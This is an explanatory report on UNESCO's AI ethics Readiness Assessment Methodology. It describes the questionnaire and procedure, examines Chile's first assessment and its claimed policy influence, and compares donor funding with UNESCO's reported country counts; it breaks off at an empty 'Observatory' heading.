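# UNESCO's AI ethics readiness assessments: the expansion from pilots to more than 50 countries, 2023–2025

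## What a readiness assessment is and how a country carries one out

The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) is a questionnaire and consultation procedure for judging how prepared a country is to govern artificial intelligence ethically. The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) wrote it and carries it out with its member states, one country at a time. Each use of the RAM is a readiness assessment, which begins with a launch event and ends with a country report containing findings and recommendations but no score. The programme began with a few pilots in 2023. In a November 2025 submission to a United Nations panel, UNESCO (2025) reported that more than 70 countries were using the RAM.

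### The Recommendation and paragraph 49

A readiness assessment measures a country against UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the organisation's General Conference adopted on 23 November 2021. The Recommendation sets out general values, such as human dignity, and then lists what governments should do in eleven policy areas, including data, gender, education and health. Its wording is seldom stronger than "should". Member states apply it "on a voluntary basis", and a government that ignores it faces no penalty. Paragraph 56 only encourages national AI strategies, which are important in what follows.

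Member states differ widely in their ability to implement UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Some have data protection authorities and AI research institutes, while others have neither and also lack reliable electricity. UNESCO recognises this in paragraph 49 and undertakes to "develop a readiness assessment methodology to assist interested Member States". The word "interested" makes participation optional. Each assessment records a country's readiness at a given moment, since the same paragraph calls readiness "a dynamic status". UNESCO also promises an Ethical Impact Assessment in paragraph 49, a companion tool for examining particular AI systems rather than whole countries.

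UNESCO's permanent staff, the Secretariat, did desk research and wrote a first draft that divided readiness into five dimensions. More than 20 experts, serving as individuals and not for their governments, then worked through the draft in five sub-groups, one for each dimension. *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*, an article on the African news site ITEdgeNews, dates this work to 2022. UNESCO launched the assessment tool in Prague on 13 December 2022, at its first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, and published the full document in 2023.

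### What the questionnaire covers

At the front of UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) stand five general questions, such as which ministries are responsible for AI and what the main obstacles to regulating it are. The rest falls into the five dimensions. A few items from each:

| Dimension | Numerical items | Items the team answers in words |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Scores on a cybersecurity index and on the Open Data Inventory | Is there a data protection law? Are there rules for government purchases of AI? |
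| Social and cultural | Gap between men and women in internet use; trust in government websites | Is there online content for training AI systems in the country's indigenous languages? |
| Scientific and educational | AI publications per capita; AI patents per capita | Is there a policy on training teachers to teach AI ethics? |
| Economic | Share of job vacancies that require AI skills; high-tech exports as a share of trade | Is there a strategy for AI's effects on the labour market? |
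| Technical and infrastructural | Share of people with electricity; distance to the nearest data centre | Does the country take part in setting international AI standards? |

Many of the numbers come from existing public datasets, such as the International Telecommunication Union's figures on internet use and the World Bank's on access to electricity. UNESCO can fill these in before the national team starts work, and the country may update them. When a dataset omits the country, the team may use local figures, even if they are not fully comparable. The cybersecurity score comes from an odd source, Comparitech, a consumer website that reviews privacy software. A footnote to the economic item on company spending on AI services defines industry code SIC 62 as securities and commodity brokers, but two items later the same code means computer programming. A team that followed the footnote would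 probably measure the wrong industry.

The qualitative questions take effort because the team has to write the answers. It usually has to state whether a law or policy exists, whether one is in preparation if not, and where the document is. Sub-questions follow, and the first is nearly always whether anyone has assessed how well the law or policy works. Data protection has eleven sub-questions, ranging from consent rules to compensation for violations. The mix of qualitative and numerical items varies a lot by dimension. The legal dimension has only two numerical items, while eight of the nine main economic items are numerical.

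When UNESCO presented the RAM in Indonesia, Rumah Pemilu's *Unesco Launches Instrument for Assessment of a Country's AI Readiness* pointed out that most earlier indices, unlike the RAM, left out a country's legal framework and its social and cultural conditions. The RAM's advantage has since shrunk, because the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI covers policy, implementation and civil society across 135 countries and jurisdictions, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026).

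### The national AI strategy question, worked through

UNESCO asks for more detail about national AI strategies than about almost anything else. The main question is whether the country has one. If it has none, the team should say whether other laws or strategies affect AI indirectly, such as a privacy law or a digital strategy, and supply names and links. Ten sub-questions then apply to the strategy or its nearest equivalent:

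1. Has anyone assessed whether it works?
2. Does it have an ethical component?
3. Did a diverse team write it?
4. Did its authors consult academics, business, civil society and others?
5. Does it refer to AI's effects on human rights?
6. Does it contain a detailed implementation plan?
7. Does a dedicated body lead the implementation?
8. Does it allocate money to the measures it recommends?
9. Does it require impact assessments before anyone deploys AI in certain domains?
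10. Does it provide for monitoring and evaluation?

Brazil illustrates what these questions can catch, although the evidence comes from its own auditors and not from a readiness assessment. Brazil launched a national AI strategy in 2021, so it would get full marks on an index that checks only whether a strategy exists. The country's federal audit court later found that the strategy had no structure for monitoring and evaluation, and that the governance arrangements needed to carry out AI policy were "not formally institutionalised", according to Global Government Forum's *Brazil's national AI strategy is unachievable, government study finds*. In RAM terms, the answer is yes to the main question, no to sub-question 10 and at best doubtful to sub-question 7, which would show officials what to fix. Brazil has since produced an AI plan with R$23 billion of investment through 2028, according to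 *Final Version* (2025) from LNCC, the national scientific computing laboratory. An assessment team could enter that plan under sub-question 8.

A yes/no index can also miss work in progress. Cambodia did not have a finalised AI strategy at the time of its country report, so such an index would record a blank. *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), an entry in an international policy database, notes that the government was working on personal data protection, cybersecurity and AI ethics guidelines.

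The RAM is not the only assessment that goes beyond whether a country has an AI strategy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, has a self-assessment in which officials tick boxes to report whether there is a national AI strategy, whether it defines responsibilities, timelines and monitoring, and whether it has a multi-year budget (OECD, 2026). This would also have revealed Brazil's missing monitoring, and much faster. But the tick-box format leaves out the explanation and combines "No" and "Don't know" in one box, though they are very different things for a government to report. The RAM's longer answers can distinguish between the two. However, UNESCO attached no scale to the ten sub-questions and did not define terms such as a "detailed" implementation plan, so two teams could read the same strategy and answer differently.

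### From first request to roadmap

UNESCO describes the procedure in an annex for its field offices. It calls the plan an example, which countries may adapt, and gives no standard duration for any step.

A country joins either at its government's request or after UNESCO's headquarters and field offices jointly select it. UNESCO then seeks high-level political backing, so that government agencies will cooperate with the people gathering answers, while it assembles a National Stakeholder Team. Ideally the team includes a UNESCO programme specialist, someone from the country's National Commission for UNESCO, a contact from the ministry in charge of AI or digital policy, people from other ministries, academics in fields such as law and computer science, and representatives of civil society and business.

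UNESCO may next hire an implementing partner, usually a local consultant or a research organisation, to coordinate the team and combine its members' contributions. Where money is short, one consultant may serve several countries. Headquarters staff help, and an outside expert in AI ethics may join them. UNESCO's main text and annex differ somewhat on who is in charge. In the main text, an independent consultant or research organisation conducts the assessment with the team's support, but in the annex the team leads and a consultant "could" come in to coordinate. The difference matters for judging how independent a country report is, because ministries sit on the team.

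The work begins with a launch event, where politicians declare their support, UNESCO trains the team in the questionnaire, and the participants agree on an action plan with milestones. Several countries may share one regional launch if the budget requires it. Midway, the team may hold a workshop to see which answers are still missing. If some data have proved hard to get, the organisers can turn to the senior officials who supported the project. At a final workshop, the team presents a draft report to a wider group and collects comments.

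UNESCO then publishes the final report on the Observatory, its website for such reports. It includes a roadmap, drawn up with the government, of the institutions the country needs to build or strengthen. UNESCO's *Chile*, the report on the first country to finish, has three parts: the questionnaire findings, a summary of concerns from a national consultation held in 2023, and the roadmap with its recommendations. A country can later ask UNESCO to assess it again and check its progress, so UNESCO keeps the documents from the first round.

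### What the design gains and costs

UNESCO states that the aim is "not to rank countries against each other". This probably makes ministries more candid, since a bad answer cannot push their country down a table. But without a ranking, the assessments attract less attention. When Oxford Insights, a consultancy, placed Kenya 93rd in the world and eighth in Africa in its 2024 index of government AI readiness, journalists could easily turn the result into a headline, as in Mwaniki's *Artificial Intelligence readiness* (2025). A country report is harder to summarise so quickly. People still look for a score. After two Dutch ministries commissioned the research group TNO Vector to apply the RAM, the group titled its own article *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI*, although the questionnaire has no scoring scale and it is hard to say what "scores well"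 means.

UNESCO has not entirely given up comparing countries. It promises "comparative information for countries to learn from each other" in the foreword to the RAM, and later allows for comparisons on specific topics. Some items also use other organizations' rankings, such as a country's place in the online course provider Coursera's table of data science skills.

*Whose readiness counts?* (2026), a study of how people within and between sectors judge their preparedness for AI and robotics, makes a good argument against league tables. A high average can hide wide disagreement, so a readiness score should be the start of a diagnosis rather than the end. The study recommends that organisations show who did the judging and that decision makers ask how much the judges disagreed. This advice is also a criticism of the RAM, because the consultant merges the members' views into one document and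 the annex does not require a record of where they differed.

Adapting the work to each country and its budget lets poor countries take part, but it also makes the assessments very different from one another. India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser also mentions adapting to the budget in its account of the method. In India, a law firm, Ikigai Law, served as implementing partner and the report drew on more than 600 people, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). In Paraguay, the digital rights group TEDIC counted just over 50 individuals and organisations. India has about 200 times as many inhabitants, so the smaller figure need not mean a thinner consultation, and the number of stakeholders consulted is a poor basis for comparing countries.

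Teams may also leave questions unanswered, as long as they cover every category. Without this allowance, a country with weak statistics could hardly finish the assessment. But unless the team explains a gap in its country report, the reader has to guess whether no relevant policy exists, nobody has the data, or the team ran out of time. Prabhakar and colleagues address this problem in their own system for scoring national AI policy. Evaluators give the lowest mark, 1 out of 5, if they search the listed documents and find nothing, but if they cannot tell, they mark the item "not scorable" and leave it out of the average.

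The most awkward choice is to have the government help assess itself. It holds much of the information, and it will probably take recommendations more seriously if it helped shape them. But the ministry that wrote the AI strategy may be on the team that judges whether the strategy has a proper budget. In its guidance, UNESCO tells teams to look for "specific political challenges" as well as shortages of money, and officials are not the best people to put those in writing. Academics and civil society members can push back, but the annex provides no formal way to do so, such as a dissenting note.

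For these reasons, readers should be careful when comparing country reports. Prabhakar and colleagues call the RAM "a diagnostic country process rather than a fixed rubric" for comparing policies. Their own rubric uses a fixed list of official documents with a cutoff date and ties every score to a specific provision. The RAM covers far more, including schools, electricity and public trust, but each country's team works at its own date and with its own mix of people. Readers can compare single figures from the same dataset and year, such as the share of people online, but mostly not the written answers. A country's own earlier report would be a fairer benchmark, although UNESCO has said that it is refining the methodology, so the questions may differ somewhat in a second round.

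## Chile, the first completed assessment, and whether it changed policy

Chile finished its readiness assessment in 2023, before any other country, and UNESCO has since used it as its main example of the RAM changing policy. UNESCO links the assessment to an updated national AI policy, an AI bill, a cybersecurity law and three open-data measures. The assessment deserves some of the credit for the policy but little for the cybersecurity law and the open-data measures, because Chilean officials had started on all of those before it ended.

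### Ministries, consultants and six workshops

UNESCO's counterpart in Chile was the Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation, led by Aisén Etcheverry. UNESCO hired Foresight, a Chilean consulting firm, as implementing partner. Foresight's staff prepared the diagnosis and drafted the country report, according to the acknowledgements in UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023). The work took less than a year, according to *RAM Methodology*, an article on the Latin American AI Index website.

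A commission of ministries worked through the questionnaire, rather than the mixed team in UNESCO's template, and outsiders took part mainly through workshops. Foresight and the ministry held these in June and July 2023 in six macro-regions, each with its own theme: work in Antofagasta, democracy in Valparaíso, government in Santiago, health, education and security in Bío Bío, regulation in Araucanía, and the environment in Magallanes. Between 28 and 38 people attended each workshop, 203 in all, and more than 100 experts joined online, hence the usual figure of 300 participants. Participants imagined good and bad versions of Chile in 2050 and worked backwards to what the country should do now.

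Three hundred participants is a respectable number, but each theme had only one regional workshop. The in-person discussion of AI and jobs involved 33 people in a mining region, and a workshop in Santiago might have produced different views. Ministry officials also reviewed the roadmap before UNESCO published it.

### Findings and recommendations

Chile spent 0.34% of its GDP on research and development in 2020, near the bottom of the OECD. In OECD data for 2022, 0.93% of men counted as AI talent, compared with only 0.43% of women. School performance does not explain this gap, since boys scored 445 and girls 442 in the OECD's science tests. High-speed fixed internet reached 69.5% of urban areas and 10.1% of rural ones. The data protection law dated from 1999, and Congress had approved only four of sixty proposed amendments to it.

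On open data, Chile scored 52.9 out of 100 in the Global Data Barometer, well above the world average of 34, but ranked only 75th of 195 countries in the Open Data Inventory. In its launch notice, UNESCO listed the score among Chile's relative strengths, but in the foreword to the country report it used the ranking as an example of work still to do.

Experts also told the team that ministries struggled to coordinate and that agencies needed clear rules on data quality before they could share information quickly and securely. These were two of the nine obstacles listed. In its November 2025 submission to the United Nations panel, UNESCO said that poor coordination on data "had resulted in" missing environmental policies, gaps in officials' knowledge and a lack of information about vulnerable groups. However, Foresight had listed the knowledge gaps and the missing information as separate obstacles,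 and the diagnosis does not show that one caused the other.

Often nobody had checked whether Chile's policies worked. The only digital education programme with an evaluation was a scheme that gave laptops to schoolchildren, and the budget office had found no evidence that it improved grades or attendance.

Foresight made twenty recommendations, marked ten as high priority, and gave most of them a responsible institution and a deadline. The main ones were to:

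- give "maximum urgency" to two bills already in Congress, one on personal data and one on cybersecurity;
- create a specialised body to monitor AI policy and the use of AI systems;
- set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI products under supervision and with looser rules;
- put ethical principles into the rules for government purchases of AI;
- update the national AI policy and its action plan;
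- help municipalities write AI strategies of their own.

### Who claims that it worked

UNESCO makes the broadest claims about the assessment's influence. When Chile presented its updated policy and its AI bill on 2 May 2024, UNESCO (2024) announced that both followed the recommendations of the country report. UNESCO's *Strategic Results Report, 2024* (2024) added the cybersecurity law, stating that Congress had passed it "following the RAM country report's concrete recommendations". The November 2025 submission added the open-data measures, describing them as steps Chile took "after conducting the RAM". UNESCO also mentions the Santiago Declaration, a call for ethical AI that governments adopted at the first Latin American and Caribbean ministerial summit on the subject.

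The passage on Chile in UNESCO's results report is closer to a success story than to an evaluation. UNESCO has an obvious interest in showing success because it raises money for this programme from donors, and it complains in the same report that it missed its funding target for carrying out the Recommendation. It also acknowledges that its programme sectors assessed their own work and that member states had adopted no outcome-level indicators.

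Etcheverry called the recommendations "invaluable in focusing efforts" during the policy update. Her ministry ran the assessment with UNESCO, wrote the policy and introduced the bill. UNESCO's approval made the policy and the bill easier to defend in Chile.

José Guridi, a co-founder of Foresight, made the most modest claim. He told indicelatam.cl that the assessment "coincided with" the policy update and started discussions in neglected areas. His firm still benefits if other governments hear that its work mattered. Foresight Consulting (2024) also published its own account of how it had gathered insights for the update. The credits of Ministerio de Ciencia's *Plan de Acción Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, the action plan for the 2021 policy, list Guridi as a coordinator and Etcheverry as a member of the expert committee. Two people who had helped make the policy therefore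 also helped assess it. The diagnosis was still critical in at least one respect, since Foresight wrote that Chile had no way of tracking whether its AI programmes worked. The country report's acknowledgements do not disclose the overlap.

### Five questions for judging the claims

Since everyone who vouches for the assessment had a part in it, the claims need checking against the record. Five questions do most of the work, for Chile or for any other country:

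1. Did the measure come after the country report?
2. Does its text cite the report?
3. Does it adopt a specific recommendation?
4. Do officials credit the report?
5. Was the measure already under way?

A yes to question 1 is necessary but proves little, because governments pass laws all the time. Officials' statements crediting the assessment are also weak evidence, particularly when made at a launch attended by UNESCO's Director-General. Question 5 matters most, because if the measure was already under way before the assessment, the assessment can at most have sped it up or changed its content, and any claim of influence needs evidence of which it did.

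| Measure | After the report? | Cites it? | Adopts a specific recommendation? | Officials credit it? | Already under way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity law and agency | Passage yes, drafting no | Very unlikely | Yes, to hurry the bill | UNESCO does, but quotes no Chilean official | Yes |
| Open-data measures | Work began before it | Unclear | Loosely | UNESCO does, but quotes no Chilean official | Yes, all three |
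| Updated AI policy | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes, the minister | Yes, alongside the assessment |
| Government's AI bill | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Yes, though less directly | Partly, through a rival bill |

The cybersecurity bill was more than a year old when the workshops began. Sebastián Piñera's government sent it to Congress in March 2022, Congress passed it in December 2023, and it became law in April 2024. When Foresight drafted the country report, before October 2023, the bill had passed its first chamber and was in the second. It already provided for the new National Cybersecurity Agency.

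Foresight recommended only speeding up the bill. Chilean presidents can formally set Congress a deadline for voting on a bill, so a tighter deadline soon after the report would be some evidence that the assessment helped. UNESCO offers no such evidence, but says that Congress passed the law following the recommendations. This is the correct order of events, but it misleadingly implies that the recommendations caused the law to pass.

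UNESCO's weakest claim concerns open data. Its 2025 list of the assessment's results includes a technical standard for publishing datasets, a public data management strategy and a relaunched open-data portal. The 2023 country report describes all three, in much the same words, as work the government's digital division was already doing. Foresight expected the new portal in 2023.

UNESCO has a much better case for having influenced Chile's updated AI policy, although the government itself had decided to update it. In the foreword to the country report, Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's Assistant Director-General, applauded that initiative and thanked Chile for inviting UNESCO to assist. Mediabanco reported that Etcheverry also reconvened the experts behind the 2021 policy after ChatGPT had made AI a public concern.

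The policy update and the assessment were nearly one project. The ministry was revising the policy's section on ethics and regulation to incorporate UNESCO's Recommendation. The original policy could hardly have included it, because the decree approving that policy (*Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, Diario Oficial, 2021) is dated 20 September 2021, two months before UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation. At the 2024 launch, Etcheverry said that the update had incorporated the results of the RAM, which had been key to identifying gaps in governance. That claim is specific enough to take seriously, and it fits the timetable.

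The article on indicelatam.cl goes further and states that the policy incorporated all the recommendations. This can't be true in any strong sense, because Foresight recommended that Congress pass two laws and that the national standards institute seek full membership of an international committee, and a policy document can endorse such steps but not carry them out. The assessment was also not the only input, since Ministerio de Ciencia's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) lists its own expert committee. According to *AI laws and regulation in Chile*, by the law firm CMS, Chile's policy explicitly endorses the OECD's AI principles and its approach also refers to UNESCO's Recommendation. That reference would not show that the country report had any influence, because the ministry could have read the Recommendation without an assessment.

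The government filed its AI bill in May 2024, and indicelatam.cl, partly relaying the minister, reports that the bill drew on the assessment's findings. Several features match Foresight's advice, such as bans on unacceptable uses, attention to levels of risk, and a body to supervise compliance. But the European Union's AI Act has them too, and the Senate names that law as the inspiration, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026). A group of legislators had also filed an AI bill in April 2023, before the workshops. According to the OECD, that bill also drew on the European act and included risk classes and a national AI commission. Congress later joined the two bills, as CADE's *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate* records. The assessment may have encouraged the government to write its own version, but Chile would probably have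 debated a European-style AI law without it.

### The AI bill after a change of government

By late 2026 the bill was in the Senate and its future was in doubt. Gabriel Boric's government had introduced it, but the government of his successor, José Antonio Kast, wants something quite different. The new science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the bill "incongruent" and looked to the United States and Singapore instead of Europe, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). In October she was preparing a more flexible text without risk categories, as Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) reported. The finance ministry and the president's advisers, among others in the government, then raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to her draft, and a large tax break for technology firms drew particular criticism, according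 to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026).

The Senate's science committee waited for the replacement but did not receive it, and in November unanimously approved the existing bill in principle. The government filed its full replacement on 4 December. Olmos and Rivera (2026) reported in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* that the replacement would let people develop and use AI without prior authorisation and would leave penalties to other laws. Boric's bill has four risk levels and its own fines.

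The replacement is partly consistent with the country report. Foresight had warned that overregulation makes innovation more expensive, and Lincolao also wants room for testing and experiments. But if her text passes, little will remain of the law that UNESCO described in 2024 as based on the assessment. Foresight had praised the "remarkable continuity" of Chile's AI policy across two governments of different coalitions, but its warning that the four-year presidential cycle is an obstacle to long-term policy now looks more accurate.

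### Why Chile may be untypical

Few countries start a readiness assessment with as much in place as Chile had. It had a national AI policy from 2021, with an action plan of 70 priority actions and 185 initiatives and a budget of about US$32 million. Its science ministry was already revising that policy, its consultants had inside knowledge of it, and two of the laws Chile most needed were well advanced in Congress.

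Chile was the easiest place for an assessment to look influential, because so much was about to happen regardless. It was also a good place for one to be useful, since a ministry that is already rewriting its policy can immediately use a list of gaps. A country with no AI policy and no bill in Congress may well not act on its report. But if such a country adopted a strategy soon afterwards, and nobody had been drafting one before the assessment, that would be stronger evidence of the RAM's influence than anything UNESCO has from Chile.

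## From pilots to 80 countries: who paid, who did the work and what the figures count

Most of the countries that followed Chile needed outside funding. UNESCO raised the money mainly from an American foundation, the Japanese government and the European Commission, and it hired firms, consultants and research centres to do much of the work. By December 2025 it said the RAM was "being implemented" in 80 countries. Far fewer had finished an assessment, and UNESCO's public statements make it hard to tell how many.

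### The donors

UNESCO described its main sources of funding in its November 2025 submission to the United Nations panel. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds AI and data projects, supported four countries in a first round (Chile, Brazil, Senegal and Morocco), five in a second and six in a third. Japan paid for six pilots, then 12 more countries, and another six in a second project. The European Commission's department for international partnerships is supporting work in 18 countries, where UNESCO is also trying out the Ethical Impact Assessment.

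These lines add up to 57 countries: 15 for the foundation, 24 for Japan and 18 for the Commission. UNESCO did not list the countries under each donor, so the total may count countries with two donors twice. Even with no overlap, the total is at least 14 short of the "over 70" countries in the same submission, and 23 short of the 80 that UNESCO announced in December.

Some of the missing countries had other funders. ITEdgeNews (2023) named a fourth funder, the Latin American development bank CAF, but did not give an amount or list the countries. The Dutch government commissioned its own assessment. The European Union also paid for assessments in Egypt and Ukraine, but it is unclear whether these are among the Commission's 18. The Commission announced its 2023 grant as help for the least developed countries, and neither Egypt nor Ukraine is one. Some of the 80 may also have joined before they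 had a budget.

The donors' interests probably influenced which countries went first. Japan's money was for Africa and small island states, and CAF works in Latin America. UNESCO had little freedom to fund other countries because, as it acknowledged in its results report for 2020–2023, it is one of very few UN agencies whose voluntary contributions are all earmarked. A government that wanted an assessment but interested no donor had to pay for it or wait.

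### What an assessment costs

The UN panel had asked contributors to include budgets. UNESCO's answer on these projects contains none, but two of the donors have published totals.

The Commission gave €4 million in June 2023, according to a UNESCO announcement that GCED Clearinghouse (2023) reposted. The money was also for a network of experts, an annual global forum and a toolkit for people who work in the courts. The McGovern Foundation listed $1.5 million for UNESCO "to promote ethical governance of AI" in *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (2023). It listed the same sum a year later in *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024), for civil society networks, policy frameworks and "knowledge resources". Neither entry mentions the RAM. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, lists a Japanese-funded project that ran from 2022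 to 2024 in *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024), but gives no budget for it.

€4 million across 18 countries is about €220,000 each, and the foundation's $3 million across its 15 countries is $200,000 each. These are crude estimates of what an assessment cost. Part of the money went to other things, which would lower the cost per assessment, but the foundation may have given more in other years, which would raise it. A reasonable guess is that each assessment cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, or less. That is little for a national policy exercise, which helps explain why UNESCO could expand so quickly.

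The McGovern Foundation has an unusually large role. It supported both the assessments and the website that publishes them, and its third round of funding pays for a synthesis of the completed assessments and for refining the methodology. It also gave the OECD $1.5 million over the same two years for an AI index, so it is backing two quite different ways of measuring countries. UNESCO says the McGovern projects include "iterative evaluation of the RAM process". This could well improve the questionnaire, but an outside evaluator would be more convincing, since UNESCO would be evaluating its own programme with the programme's own funding.

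### Who did the work

In 2023 UNESCO said that national experts, whom it would hire, would conduct each assessment. The arrangements turned out to be more varied. These are some of them:

| Country | National counterpart | Implementing partner | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Education and interior ministries | TNO Vector, a research group | The two ministries commissioned it |
| India | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Ikigai Law, a law firm | McGovern Foundation |
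| Ukraine | Ministry of Digital Transformation | PMCG, a consulting firm | European Union |
| Egypt | Ministry of Communications and Information Technology | None named | European Union |
| Nine countries in southern and eastern Africa | Various ministries | Global Center on AI Governance, a research centre | Donor unclear |

The partner's profession probably affects the result. A law firm will know more about the legal dimension of the questionnaire than the technical one. TNO Vector could draw on years of its own research on Dutch digital policy to fill in about a hundred indicators, and it held two expert workshops in 2024. Few countries have such an institute. TNO's researchers said other countries had asked them, through UNESCO, for advice on using the method.

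Ukraine's assessment follows UNESCO's template fairly closely, despite the war. PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine* describes a steering committee of ministries, regulators, academics, civil society, companies and international organisations, which guides the project and validates its milestones. PMCG is to deliver a diagnostic report, a synthesis report and a policy-oriented country report. In Egypt, the ministry developed the report with UNESCO's Cairo office, according to EU Neighbours South's *EU and Egypt Launch AI Readiness Report* (2025).

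The most ambitious arrangement is in Africa, where UNESCO appointed one team at the Global Center on AI Governance, which has its roots in South Africa, to lead the assessments in Botswana, Kenya, Malawi, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, Rwanda, South Africa and Zimbabwe, according to the centre's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The team worked with ministries and local experts in each country.

Using one research centre for nine countries has advantages. The governments got researchers who already knew the questionnaire and the region. The centre also produces the Global Index on Responsible AI, so it had data on many of the same subjects. Hiring and training nine consultants would have cost more, and some would have been learning on the job. A single team can also notice when a problem in one country, such as Malawi, has a solution in another, such as Rwanda.

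But one team writing nine reports may bring the same diagnosis and recommendations to very different countries. Mauritius is a small island state and Mozambique is large and much poorer, so they should not get similar roadmaps. Only two of the nine reports were public by early 2025, so outsiders could hardly check whether this had happened. The centre was also busy launching an index of 138 countries and two university courses in its first year, and a year later it had a team of 13, according to its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026).

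Independence is another concern. The centre's African observatory, whose team led the assessments, also advises governments on AI policy, so it could assess a policy it helped to write. Foresight was in a similar position in Chile. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but the country reports should disclose them.

UNESCO also has a pool of outside specialists called AI Ethics Experts without Borders. ITU describes it as an international group of consultants, academics, officials and people from companies who advise governments on request, mainly using the RAM and the Ethical Impact Assessment. Slides from an Asian Development Bank (ADB) event, *2021 UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2024), describe a roster that UNESCO manages "for deployment in beneficiary countries".

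The network could matter most after an assessment, when a ministry has a list of recommendations and nobody to carry them out. However, neither description gives the number of experts or missions. The start date is also uncertain. In its 2023 announcement, UNESCO dates the launch to June 2023, when the Commission agreed to fund the network, while ITU dates it to February 2024. The earlier date is probably when the funding was launched.

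### What UNESCO's figures count

UNESCO's totals rise steadily from 2023 to 2025, but they do not all count the same thing.

The earliest figure is from June 2023, when nearly 30 countries had "already started using" the Recommendation, according to ArtDependence's *AI : Partnership Between UNESCO and the EU* (2023). Using the Recommendation need not involve the RAM. Later that year, UNESCO announced that 50 countries were "engaged" with it in implementing the RAM and named 27 of them. In October, the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure's *Designing Institutional Frameworks for the Ethical Governance of AI in the Netherlands* (2023) reported that UNESCO was "assisting over fifty countries" in applying the Recommendation, which is also broader than implementing the RAM.

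In its results report for 2020–2023, UNESCO counted 50 countries that had "implemented" the RAM. "Implemented" can hardly mean "finished" here, since even Chile finished only in 2023, and the African centre had completed just four of its nine assessments more than a year later. Most likely the report used the word for the same 50 countries previously described as "engaged".

For 2024, UNESCO reported "assisting 60" member states in putting the Recommendation's principles into law and policy. That December, Gabriela Ramos said in the McGovern Foundation's announcement that UNESCO was "actively implementing" the Recommendation in over 60 countries. In the November 2025 submission, the figure of over 70 countries refers specifically to the RAM, which was "currently being implemented" there. The reported figure rose to 80 within a few weeks, but the lower number may date from the summer because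 contributions to the panel were due by 31 August.

ITU's catalogue also gives a similar figure, more than 70, for the member states in the Group of Friends of the Recommendation, an alliance of governments that promote it. A government can join this group without starting the questionnaire.

The table compares the main figures with the number of assessments known to have finished and the number of country reports known to be public. The last two columns give minimum counts, based on dated launch notices, library entries and annual reports.

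| Date | UNESCO's figure | Its wording | Completed, at least | Published, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Nearly 30 | "started using" the Recommendation | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2023 | 50 | "engaged" in, or had "implemented", the RAM | 1 | 1 |
| Winter 2024–25 | Over 60 | "actively implementing" the Recommendation | 5 | 3 |
| November 2025 | Over 70 | RAM "currently being implemented" | 10 | 5 |
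| December 2025 | 80 | RAM "being implemented" | 10 | 5 |

The ten completed assessments are those of Chile, the Netherlands, Egypt, Bangladesh, Senegal and Indonesia, and four from the African centre. UNESCO quoted the findings from Senegal and Indonesia in its submission. The five public reports are those of Chile, Kenya, South Africa, the Netherlands and Bangladesh.

The true numbers are surely higher, because launches in small countries attract little press, and Brazil and Morocco, which started alongside Chile, may well have finished early too. But unreported launches can't explain the whole gap between the minimum count and UNESCO's. Even if the real number of completed assessments in November 2025 was double the minimum, it was still under a third of the countries UNESCO counted.

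The nine African countries provide a better estimate because UNESCO listed all nine as "engaged" in 2023, so their progress can be tracked from then. By early 2025, four had completed an assessment, and two of those, Kenya and South Africa, had a public report. If all 50 countries moved at the same pace, about 22 had completed an assessment by then and about 11 had published a report. This is a rough extrapolation from one region and one implementing partner, but it is probably closer to the correct figure than either 50 or the minimums in the table.

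India was slower. It was on the 2023 list, but its report came out on 16 February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, according to UNESCO (2026). After a delay of more than two years, some findings about a country's AI industry or laws will be out of date by the time they are published.

More countries finished around the same time. Laos scheduled its launch for 27 January 2026, according to UNESCO (2026). El Salvador's government AI agency has presented a report, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*, and UNESCO has released one on Bahrain, according to MEA Tech Watch's *UNESCO releases global report on Bahrain’s AI readiness*. Cambodia's report is in the OECD's policy database as *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025*. With these and India, at least 15 countries had finished by mid-2026. The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports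 Observatory* also lists Ghana and Ukraine as published cases, but it wrongly describes the RAM as scoring countries, so its list needs checking. UNESCO was still adding countries in May 2026, when Kazakhstan launched its assessment, as reported in AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026).

UNESCO could clear this up in one sentence by stating how many assessments are complete and how many are under way, as the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) does for its own national AI assessments. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) reports 26 completed between 2024 and 2026 and ten more under way. UNDP may have completed about as many assessments as UNESCO, although its programme sounds much smaller.

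### The Observatory

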